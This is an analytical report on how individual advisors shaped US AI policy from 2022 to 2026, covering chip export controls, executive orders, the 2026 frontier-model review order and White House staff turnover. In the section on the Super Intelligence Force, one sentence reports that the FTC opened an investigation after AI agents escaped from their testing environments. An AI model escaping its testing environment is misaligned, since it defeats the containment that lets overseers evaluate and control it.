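Companies had little reason to resist the order, because they had already promised much of what it required. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks. Eight more joined in September.

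Deputy Chief of Staff Bruce Reed led the work. Biden and Chief of Staff Jeff Zients had put him in charge of AI strategy, according to the profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, and that spring Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who campaigns about the dangers of technology, to the White House. Buchanan became the special advisor on AI. Former President Obama also helped by speaking to company leaders, researchers and advocates.

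Biden himself seems to have cared about AI. Reed told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The last review of the draft was supposed to take 30 minutes but took 70. White House officials had reason to describe the president as deeply involved, but the meeting's length is a specific detail and probably accurate.

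The disagreement was mostly among Democrats. Some worried about discrimination, surveillance and jobs, while others worried about catastrophic risks from more capable models. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes a Politico article that interpreted the order's length as an effort to "paper over" this split.

The first group's work had produced an alternative a year earlier, when OSTP, under Alondra Nelson, published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered* lists protection against biased algorithms, privacy and a right to human oversight among the blueprint's principles. If Nelson had been given Reed's assignment, the order would probably have focused on people harmed by AI systems already in use, and might well have had no computing threshold. The threshold depends on the same belief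 about computing power that Chhabra's team had brought to the chip controls, and Buchanan had come from the same think tank as Chhabra.

Reed and Buchanan therefore probably shaped the order's terms a good deal, but without them other people would still have produced some kind of order. ChatGPT had made an order politically attractive, and Congress wasn't close to passing a law. Zients pushed agencies to work fast, but he said Biden had told him the government couldn't move at its normal pace. Developers began reporting in early 2024. Commerce proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule that September and hadn't finished it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

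### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Three days after taking office, Trump ordered his staff to write a replacement for Biden's policy within 180 days. They published the AI Action Plan on 23 July. OSTP director Michael Kratsios, AI czar David Sacks and acting national security advisor Marco Rubio signed it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who had joined OSTP that spring, wrote most of it.

Ball describes drafting the plan in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. The White House asked the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 comments. He found some very useful, particularly those on electricity for data centers. Dairy farmers' groups also wrote in, but he left out a section on agriculture because he had too few proposals he was confident in. By late April he had a draft that was about three-quarters the same as the final version. Most of the research behind it was done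 before he took the job, since he thinks the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas.

The remaining time went to clearing the plan with agencies. Seventeen offices had gradually weakened President Clinton's order on children's health, and Ball designed his process to avoid that. He sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, so the plan went through 20 to 40 small reviews at once. Agencies saw the whole text only at the end. When two agencies disagreed, the person drafting the plan decided. In late May, Rubio reorganized the National Security Council staff, and its AI work passed to OSTP and largely to Ball.

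A different drafter would almost certainly have written a different document, but it is hard to say how different because no rival draft is public. The White House had also screened for agreement more directly than Krasner described. Ball says the personnel office asked candidates to predict Trump's position on questions he had never discussed with them. A drafter who passes that interview will write partly what he thinks the president would want.

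Much of the plan continued earlier policy. Ball kept the Commerce Department's model-testing office at the center of evaluating dangerous capabilities, along with Biden-era ideas about screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing data centers. He recommended closing gaps in the existing chip controls and didn't propose removing any. He put less emphasis than Biden's staff on building data centers on federal land, because he thought it was politically awkward and that land wasn't really in short supply. The clearest break was over what Trump's supporters call "woke AI". One recommendation was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

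The best evidence that the drafter mattered came after Ball left in August. A draft executive order on state AI laws, leaked in November, referred to a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) points out that this would have been a big change from the Action Plan, which had seemed to take such risks seriously. In the four months between the two documents, the people writing for Trump had changed. The version he signed omitted the phrase, so someone in the White House evidently objected.

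The plan's major limit was that it contained only recommendations. Ball thought agencies would carry them out only as long as senior people in the White House kept caring about them, with a call to the chief of staff as the last resort. He left partly because he believed someone else would be better at getting agencies to act. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing with Kratsios on what Congress could do to help.

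### Chip sales to China in 2025

Trump's administration went back and forth on the chip controls all year, though most people in the industry had expected him to tighten them. Three Nvidia products were involved: the H20, a weakened chip designed to comply with Biden's rules; the much more powerful H200; and the Blackwell chips, Nvidia's best.

| 2025 | Decision | Who got what they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
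| Early April | White House puts planned limits on the H20 on hold | Nvidia |
| Mid-April | Commerce requires licenses for the H20, which ends sales | Officials who wanted tighter controls |
| July | Administration promises to grant the licenses | Nvidia, Sacks |
| August | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay 15 percent of these sales to the government | Trump |
| October | Trump doesn't offer Blackwell chips to China's leader, Xi Jinping | Rubio, Lutnick, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer |
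| December | Trump allows H200 sales in return for 25 percent | Nvidia, Sacks |

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had repeated access to Trump. In early April he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost guests $1 million each. In *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported that the White House then shelved limits on the H20 chip, and one of their sources said Nvidia had promised new investments in American data centers. They couldn't establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump that night. The White House imposed the limits within days.

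In July Huang met Trump in the Oval Office, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*, which cites The New York Times. Sacks attended and supported Huang, and by the end of nearly an hour Trump had agreed to let the chips go back on sale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't want Huawei's products to become the world standard. Yellen's Treasury had made a similar argument in 2022 and lost.

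Trump had reasons of his own. China had cut exports of rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need, and the White House wanted them restored. In May it restricted exports of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to resume some shipments. Trump had made a similar trade in 2018, before Sacks worked for him. His Commerce Department banned sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecom company, and he reversed the ban while negotiating with Xi. The 15 percent payment also looks like his own idea. He told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20 percent, and neither Sacks nor the advocates of tighter controls had publicly proposed such a charge.

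Sacks consistently called in public for more exports. In September he urged senators to drop a proposal that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, as Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) describes. Lutnick's position varied by chip. He defended selling the H20 in July but opposed selling Blackwell in October.

That October argument is the clearest case of advisors stopping a sale. Huang wanted permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, and Trump was about to meet Xi in South Korea. Mint's *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (2025), a Wall Street Journal report, says that Rubio and other senior officials told Trump the sales would threaten national security. Trump left the subject out of the meeting. The advisors' victory was only partial, because less than six weeks later he approved sales of the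 H200, a far better chip than any Biden's rules had allowed.

Trump's reasons in December had more to do with China's behavior than with any one advisor. China had told its companies to stop buying the H20, which helped Huawei. Officials considered everything from selling no AI chips to selling enough to overwhelm Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), and Trump concluded that the H200 was a smaller risk because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. Sacks backed the decision, and within the week he said that China appeared to be rejecting the H200 too.

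Some of the people who would have argued against these sales were gone. In early April Trump fired David Feith, who had Chhabra's old responsibilities at the National Security Council, after meeting Laura Loomer, an activist who accused officials of disloyalty. The administration later closed Feith's directorate. The Commerce bureau that writes export controls lost at least 30 percent of the relevant staff. Trump also withdrew his nomination of Landon Heid, another advocate of tough controls, for a senior post there.

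Feith's firing helps show how much he influenced chip policy because it apparently had nothing to do with chips. Policy first tightened after he left, since officials had been preparing the H20 limits for months, and then loosened three months later, in July. This suggests his influence was not decisive, because otherwise policy should have loosened when he left. The timing is still consistent with the weaker claim that a working directorate would have made the July reversal slower and more contested.

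Sacks probably wasn't necessary to the reversal. Without him, Huang would still have had access to Trump, China would still have controlled the rare earths, and Lutnick and Bessent would still have supplied reasons. If Feith or Heid had been czar, Trump would probably still have made some trade, perhaps of a weaker chip or at a later date. The comparison with 2022 also supports this view. Biden and Trump both heard the argument for keeping China dependent on American technology, and Biden rejected it with a strong staff arguing against it. Trump accepted it after losing most of that staff, but he had also shown in 2018 that he would trade away export controls, and Huawei's progress had since strengthened the argument.

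### The fight over state AI laws

Preempting state AI laws was more Sacks's project than any other decision covered here. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it, saying that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. Republicans tried to use the 2025 budget bill to pause state AI laws. They tied the pause to federal broadband money and, near the end, exempted some laws on children's online safety. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

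Supporters tried again that autumn to pass preemption in the annual defense bill. Trump publicly backed a ban in November, and the draft executive order leaked at about the same time. The White House appeared to put the order on hold while it lobbied Congress. In early December congressional leaders left preemption out of the defense bill too, and on 11 December Trump signed the order.

The opposition included people Trump usually listens to. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, went to Mar-a-Lago to lobby against Sacks's policies, and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected. That week populist conservatives offered the White House two alternative drafts of the order, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). The White House adopted neither draft.

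The signed order contained some concessions, and Mintz's *Federal Takeover of AI Governance* (2025) suggests they were meant to head off opposition. Trump's staff dropped an attack on California's law requiring safety plans, along with the line about speculative risks. They also promised that the bill they would propose to Congress wouldn't override state laws protecting children, but that exception didn't cover the lawsuits or the grants. Another change increased Sacks's power by requiring agencies to consult him about which grants to withhold.

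Since an executive order can't cancel a state law, this one couldn't do what the two failed bills would have done.

| What supporters of preemption wanted | What Trump could order | What he couldn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strike down existing state laws | A Justice Department task force to sue states | Make judges agree; Bullock thinks the main constitutional argument is weak |
| Deter new state laws | A search for grants that agencies could withhold, including broadband money | Ignore the conditions Congress had written into each grant program |
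| Set one national standard | A draft bill from Sacks and Kratsios, and reviews by two regulators | Pass the bill |

Bullock thought the grants were the strongest part. More than $21 billion of the broadband money was potentially at stake. Small conservative states with many rural residents need that money most. California and New York, whose AI laws matter most to the large developers, could more easily do without it.

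The order had modest results. The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026, but the task force had filed no lawsuits when Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) appeared. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that Colorado did repeal the one state law the order had criticized by name. Colorado's legislators had already postponed that law in August 2025, so the order probably wasn't the only cause.

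Congress remained the main obstacle to preempting state AI laws. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would block state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress still hadn't passed a preemption law by early December.

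Sacks does fairly well under the replacement test here. According to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story, the White House had shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it, so Trump didn't simply hand him a policy to carry out. Another czar might have given up after the 99 to 1 vote, or offered a compromise like the preemption proposal Ball published after leaving the government, which included transparency rules partly intended to protect children. But the companies would have kept lobbying whoever had the job, and Trump clearly liked the idea of a single national approval. Bannon, an opponent with a motive to say so, claimed that Sacks had misled Trump about what an order could do, but at the signing Trump did talk as though companies would no longer need to satisfy each state.

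### Sacks's investments

Sacks worked for the government part-time while remaining a technology investor, an arrangement that required ethics waivers, which the White House gave him. In late 2025, The New York Times reported, based on public documents, that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had kept more than 400 stakes in AI-related technology companies. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the White House had given him "sham ethics waivers" designed to let him profit from his position.

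Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in investments, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His lawyers denied that he had influenced government purchasing or helped particular companies, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks*. Bannon, who was not an ally of Sacks, said he was less worried about the conflicts than about Sacks's judgment.

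Sacks's holdings are a good reason to discount his advice, but they aren't proof that his investments changed policy. Marc Andreessen and other investors made the same arguments in public, and someone from the same circle with no AI investments might have made them too. Appointing a czar from outside the technology industry would have been a bigger change, and there is no sign that Trump considered it in 2025.

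### What changed with the person

The table gives a judgment on each part of the five decisions. "Yes" means that another plausible person in the job would probably have produced something noticeably different.

| Decision | Goal | Instrument | Terms | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 chip controls | No | No | Yes: covering AI chips broadly | Partly: opponents delayed it, Taiwan sped it up |
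| 2023 order | No | No | Yes: the computing threshold | Partly |
| AI Action Plan | No | No | Yes, within Trump's known views | No: Trump set the deadline |
| 2025 chip sales | No | No | Partly: which chips | Mostly no: it followed talks with China |
| Preemption order | Partly | Partly: an order after Congress refused | Partly | Yes |

The terms of a decision changed with the person involved more often than its other parts did, as Kalil's career and the nuclear cases would suggest. But terms are also the easiest part to trace to someone, because drafts and staff arguments are mostly about them. An advisor who quietly talked a president out of a goal would leave much less evidence. Terms can matter as much as goals. The difference between controlling chipmaking machines and controlling AI chips was worth billions of dollars a year to Nvidia and may have affected how quickly Chinese companies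 could train better models.

Chhabra's group, Buchanan and Ball all had access, and all had worked out and published their ideas before they arrived, so their bosses could see what views they were hiring. Sullivan already thought chips mattered when he hired people who had spent years writing about them. Some of what looks like the staff's influence is therefore the influence of whoever hired them.

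Sacks had more access to the president than any of them but achieved less in law. He helped loosen chip controls, which Commerce could do on its own authority, and got an executive order against state AI laws. But both attempts to block those laws through Congress failed, and most of the state laws he opposed were still in force when he stepped down as czar in March 2026.

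## The 2026 order on reviewing frontier models, and who controlled AI policy afterwards

The clearest recent test of how much one advisor can change AI policy came in May and June 2026. President Trump was about to sign an order on testing frontier models when David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar two months earlier, phoned him to object. Trump called off the signing, then signed a very similar order twelve days later. The May draft leaked, so the two versions can be compared.

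### The response to Mythos

In April Anthropic decided not to release its new Mythos model to the public because it feared that hackers would use it to attack critical infrastructure. It shared Mythos with the US government and a small group of companies, many of which make software that much of the internet depends on. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. The White House scrutinized OpenAI's GPT-5.5 less, although OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had found it almost as capable as Mythos, and no written rule explained the difference.

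Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the administration's response, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also worked on it. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some officials wanted to make testing compulsory for every new model, while others wanted to require it only from companies with government contracts. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said publicly that new models should go through something like the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for drugs. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department also fought to keep the job of testing models, which the intelligence agencies wanted to take over.

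Several weeks of this produced a draft that made review voluntary. A developer could ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking abilities passed a classified threshold. If it was, the developer could let the government examine it first, then give access to selected "trusted partners", such as companies running critical infrastructure, so that they could fix the flaws it found before the public got it. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

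Officials had dropped compulsory testing before Sacks called anyone. If Wiles's rebuke helped end that idea, she may have affected the policy more than Sacks did. But Trump probably wouldn't have accepted Hassett's proposal, whoever was chief of staff.

### The canceled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony in the Oval Office the next afternoon. The White House canceled it about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already flying in. Two law professors, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), give this account in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.

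Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier in the week and had reportedly indicated he wouldn't oppose it. On Thursday morning he called Trump. One official said he did so "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Kahn, citing Politico, reports Sacks argued that voluntary testing would work like a license in practice and slow down new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

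Reports differ on what part Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg played. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but doesn't quote them or describe what they said. Their companies, xAI and Meta, hadn't commented when Axios published. Kahn describes the calls as part of the lobbying against the order, and adds that opponents also tried to get Vice President JD Vance's staff to object. He relied partly on other news reports, so his article only weakly confirms the Axios one. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention only Sacks's call.

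Axios quoted an anonymous source familiar with the matter who called the order "just something doomers wanted". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) appears to attribute the remark to Sacks, but Axios is closer to the original source, so it's safer to treat the speaker as unidentified.

A more mundane explanation for the postponement is that some of the guests couldn't come. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* reports this from some of its four sources, but says the reason wasn't entirely clear. The guests' absence may have been a factor, but Trump told reporters the same day that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

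### The May draft and the June order

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Lennett calls the May draft "nearly identical" to it. The table compares the most disputed clauses.

| Clause | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, 2 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for government review | Up to 90 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Classified benchmark of hacking ability | The National Security Agency (NSA) leads | The NSA's director decides which models count, after consulting other officials |
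| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Licensing | Section 3(c) denies any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | Same disclaimer |
| Treasury | Runs a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Same, with 30 days to set it up |

The table may not show another change. Mitchell's sources told her on the day of the canceled ceremony that Cairncross would design the voluntary framework. In the signed order, several agencies design it, and the cyber director is one of the officials they consult. Either his office lost that role in those twelve days, or her sources were describing an older version.

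The cut from 90 days to 30 lowered only the upper limit on reviews in a voluntary program, and a developer could have offered a week under either limit. The shorter limit also helps the testers by reducing how many models they might have to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in about three months. If all six had qualified and each had spent the maximum time in review, the testers would have had about six models under review at any time with the 90-day limit, and about two with the 30-day limit.

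That makes it harder to attribute the shorter review window to Sacks alone. He and industry leaders had objected to the delay, but Axios also reported a concern that a 90-day review might keep companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. An official who supported the order could have shortened the window for that reason, or because the testers couldn't keep up.

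The order did very little to address the rest of Sacks's case. The licensing disclaimer was already in the draft, and nothing in the signed version would stop a later president from making the program compulsory. The law firm Ropes & Gray told clients that the new arrangements could "harden into de facto compliance expectations", which is close to what Sacks had reportedly told Trump. Another firm, Taft, also wrote in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part might become an industry norm. If Sacks was mainly worried that the program would work like a licensing requirement in practice, he delayed the order without getting what he wanted.

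### How much the telephone call changed

In a piece published on 26 May, when the order looked dead or close to it, Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that US policy on AI was "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last". That now looks too strong, because Trump later signed the order, so people who wanted it evidently reached him too. Their complaint about the process is more convincing. Officials had negotiated for weeks and briefed the companies. Then one man who no longer had a staff post, and who had apparently raised no objection at the briefings, undid the plan for the day without telling anyone. A president who decides this way gives a lot of influence to anyone who can phone him at the right moment.

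One of Axios's sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks only reminded the president of his own opinion, and another caller could have done the same. Trump's public reason fits this explanation, since he had been talking about beating China on AI long before that Thursday. But the same source thought the order was unnecessary, and so had a motive for presenting the cancellation as the president's own conviction. The explanation also doesn't account for Trump signing the order on 2 June, when he could have let it die.

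It isn't clear from public accounts what mattered most in Trump's decision to return to the order. Bessent's side of the administration still wanted it. Trump was also under pressure from his own supporters, since Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just asked him for mandatory tests. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favored government testing of models before release. The 30-day limit may have let him say he had fixed the problem.

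Most of the text survived, which is evidence for the view that agencies and outside events determine policy. Mythos had made some kind of testing plan attractive, and the departments had bargained over the details. However, comparing two drafts can't show influence that somebody had before the first one. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the drafters wrote the licensing disclaimer because they expected people to call the program a license in disguise. Sacks had spent more than a year in the White House making arguments of that kind, so his views, or those of people like him, probably limited the draft before he phoned.

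Under the replacement test, the call probably caused the twelve-day delay and contributed to the shorter review. It didn't change the goal or the instrument. Even its effect on the delay is uncertain, because if the Axios report is right, Trump would have heard from Musk and Zuckerberg whether or not Sacks spoke up.

Bessent's influence on the order may be clearer than Sacks's. A tech industry source asked Axios why the Treasury was involved, since the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the standards institute at Commerce usually handle software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein guess that the Treasury got the job because of Bessent's "outsized" role after Mythos appeared. A different treasury secretary would probably have left the clearinghouse to CISA. The clause giving the Treasury this role stayed in the order despite objections in May.

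### The summer after the order

Within two weeks of the signing, the government was also controlling frontier models outside the voluntary program, through Commerce Department export controls that had taken two Anthropic models offline. Section 3(c) didn't prevent this because it covers only its own section of the order. Sacks had helped to shorten a voluntary review, but the same administration soon did something much closer to what he said he feared.

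Isenstadt and Curi report that Cairncross held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer to deal with the consequences. Meanwhile, the offices with technical expertise were losing people. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that Chris Fall, who directed Commerce's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, resigned in July after three months without a public explanation.

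### From the "AI Force" to the Super Intelligence Force

On the weekend of 19 September, Trump announced that he was creating an "AI Force", modeled on the Space Force from his first term, and would soon name a new czar. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) reports that his advisors hadn't expected the announcement. He said he wanted to "cherish" the technology and deal with its harms through the existing criminal justice system. By then prominent people in the industry were calling for a slowdown, and Trump wanted the public to see them as "doomers" and focus on the economic benefits instead.

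If the advisors really were surprised, this is a fairly clear case of a president setting the goal himself, though not a perfect one, since Trump talks to many people who don't work for him. Curi reports that one of them, Sacks, was still in touch with Trump and arguing for a light touch, though people close to Sacks thought he was unlikely to return as czar.

Trump had more ideas of his own that month. On 29 September he signed an order telling agencies to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of its old name. At about the same time he brought company leaders to the White House to sign a one-page safety accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined. The accord has no penalties or deadlines, and the Associated Press story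 in Fortune described it as a way for companies to police themselves.

In October the AI Force became the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the new czar, leads with three others:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office

According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Vance and Bessent are also members of the task force. Stan points out that it has no statutory authority, no budget and no fixed place in the government.

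Its members do have legal powers in their own jobs, though, and some were already using them against the companies they were supposed to coordinate with. Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, after AI agents escaped from their testing environments. Michael had been the public face of the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic earlier in the year.

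Gold reported that by 19 October the task force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton was getting mostly good reviews in Washington. Another chair would probably have taken a similar approach. Trump had already said in September that he would rely on existing criminal law, and the June order had told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The task force also had no powers of its own, and its members were officials who each enforce existing statutes, so it was unlikely to do much else.

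### After Wiles

Stephen Miller replaced Wiles on 9 November, and she moved to Trump's political operation (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) describes the change as a possible sign of a harder line on Iran and immigration. AI doesn't seem to have been the reason for it. Wiles may still have influence over AI policy, though. Sacks was able to stop a signing in May after losing his staff post in March, and Wiles, who now runs the president's politics, can presumably still reach him directly too.

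Miller's first visible effect on the AI team was the departure of Cairncross, who left on 19 November, ten days after Miller started. By one account Miller pushed him out, and by another he left amicably. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) quotes the Axios reporter Marc Caputo as saying, "Some say he was fired. Others say he quit."

A third explanation is outside events. Microsoft's email service, the air traffic system and several large banks had all had outages in the preceding days, and Matishak also reports disruptions to the NSA's classified network. Officials insisted that there was no sign of a coordinated cyberattack. A cyber director without a technical background would have been in a weak position that week under any chief of staff. Cairncross came from Republican politics, while Kirsten Davies, whom Trump chose to succeed him, had been head of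 information security at Unilever before she went to the Pentagon.

At first Davies was going to be acting director as well, but four days later the White House gave that job to Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 23 November). If the Senate doesn't vote on Davies before January, she will need Democratic support.

The Information called the situation a "void". In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), a former senior official said constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". Another former official thought the changes could give Clayton more influence over cybersecurity and concentrate authority in the White House. These judgments can both be true, because Clayton now has more formal control of AI and cyber policy than anyone has had since 2022, but he also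 has to run the intelligence agencies. The White House responded that Clayton's jobs overlap and that it is taking a "whole-of-government approach".

Turnover could change how the June order works even if its text stays the same, because the order assigns duties to offices and many of the people who held those offices in June have left. The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director before deciding that a model is covered. That used to mean consulting Cairncross, who represented a separate White House office. It now means consulting Clayton, who already oversees the NSA as intelligence director, so the consultation is a weaker check. The NSA must also consult CISA, which has an acting head. Trump's nominee to run it, the Palantir executive Mike LoSapio, faces opposition from senators of both parties. CISA's advice may also be limited for a while because of the 2025 layoffs. Sabin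 reports that the agency was processing about 400 job candidates and planned to hire at least 600 more.

It's hard to tell from outside how the task force has done since Wiles left, because recent reporting has been much more about who is in charge than about anything the group has produced. Its chair has gained a title, but the group has lost the chief of staff who had been coordinating AI policy. Its 120 days end around 1 February 2027, and its conclusions will go to Trump and to a chief of staff who didn't help set it up.

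### Decisions that would show whether the new people matter

The task force's conclusions are the first place to look for an effect of Wiles's departure. If it recommends enforcing current law, her departure made no visible difference, because that was already the plan in October. A proposal to make testing compulsory, or to end the testing program, would be more informative, particularly if Trump accepted it. He has been on record since September as preferring existing criminal law, before either Clayton or Miller had any formal role in AI policy, and researchers usually lack this kind of evidence.

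Cairncross's unfinished work is a smaller and cleaner test of how much individual advisors matter. According to Axios, his office was privately telling people in May that it had planned other AI security projects besides the executive order. If Davies or Clayton carries them out, they belonged to the office. If they are dropped, they probably depended on Cairncross or on Lind, his head of policy. Nobody has published a list of the projects, so outsiders may never learn what happened to them.

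If Bessent left the government and the next Treasury secretary handed the department's clearinghouse to CISA, that would be good evidence that the Treasury had it because of him. A transfer while he is still secretary would suggest that Miller or Davies had won an argument against him.

The next order Sacks dislikes should give some evidence of his influence. In May he got a delay and perhaps a shorter deadline. If Trump hears the same objections to the next order and still signs it on schedule, either Sacks's influence has shrunk or the pressure for oversight has grown. More than 60 of Trump's allies were already asking for mandatory tests in May.

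Miller's arrival coincided with the midterm defeat, and from January Democrats will control the Senate, hold hearings and decide which nominees get through. This adds another possible explanation for anything that changes after his arrival. Another frontier model with unusual hacking abilities could also appear at any time. The administration's response could then be compared with its response to Mythos in the spring, when Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross took about two months to get from the model's appearance to a signed order.

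## How long policy made by an advisor lasts

Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross both worked on the June 2026 testing order, and both left their posts within six months of Trump signing it. If an advisor's policies usually fade once the advisor leaves, an ally in the White House is worth much less than it seems. How much less depends on how long advisors stay, whether later presidents revoke their policies, and whether agencies carry them out in the meantime.

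### How long senior staff stay

Kathryn Dunn Tenpas, a political scientist at Brookings, tracks departures among the most senior staff in the Executive Office of the President, whom she calls the "A Team". Her figures exclude Cabinet secretaries, count promotions as departures, and count each position only once, when its first holder leaves. Most of the figures below come from Brookings' *The Biden A Team after 24 months* (2023), and the newest comes from Brookings' *Tracking turnover in the second Trump administration* (2026).

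| President | Share of the original A Team gone |
| --- | --- |
| Trump, first term | 66% after two years |
| Reagan | 57% after two years |
| Biden | 40% after two years |
| George H. W. Bush | 25% after two years |
| Obama | 24% after two years |
| Trump, second term | 37% after 17 months (17 June 2026) |

If Trump's staff kept leaving at the rate of those 17 months, half of the original team would be gone by late February 2027. An advisor who started in October 2026, as AI czar Jay Clayton did, would have slightly less than a 50 percent chance of staying until Trump's term ends in January 2029. These estimates are rough because staff don't leave at a steady rate. About 8 percent of Biden's team left in his first year and 32 percent in his second.

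The AI posts seem to turn over faster. David Sacks was czar for about 14 months, and Cairncross was cyber director for about 15. Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI policy advisor, served for about 17 months before leaving to start an outside institution on AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). An average of these three would be too low because it excludes people still in their posts, such as Michael Kratsios, who has run OSTP since March 2025.

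Even so, 14 months is short compared with the time it takes to make a policy. Biden's staff started on his chip controls during the transition, but the controls came out more than 20 months after he took office. An advisor with Sacks's tenure would have left before they appeared.

Staff turnover in Trump's first year back was just under 30 percent, compared with a little over a third in 2017. Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026) suggests that hiring for loyalty may have made the staff more stable, because loyal staff have fewer disagreements. If so, advisors stay longer, but their departures should also matter less, because the White House screens their successors for the same loyalty. The National Security Council staff, which had designed Biden's chip controls, was an exception. It had all of the forced resignations that Brookings counted in 2025.

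Less senior people matter too, because they often turn an order into a rule or a program. The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* counts 934 departures among lower-level political appointees in the first 18 months of Trump's second term, compared with 592 for his first term and 432 for Biden.

### Whether later presidents revoke it

Most executive orders outlast the staff who wrote them, and presidents have revoked only about a quarter of them. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) examines revocations from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates the risk each year that an order still in force will end. This method accounts for orders still in force in 2013, whereas averaging the lifetimes of only the revoked orders would make orders look too short-lived, just as averaging the tenures of Sacks, Cairncross and Krishnan makes those tenures look too short.

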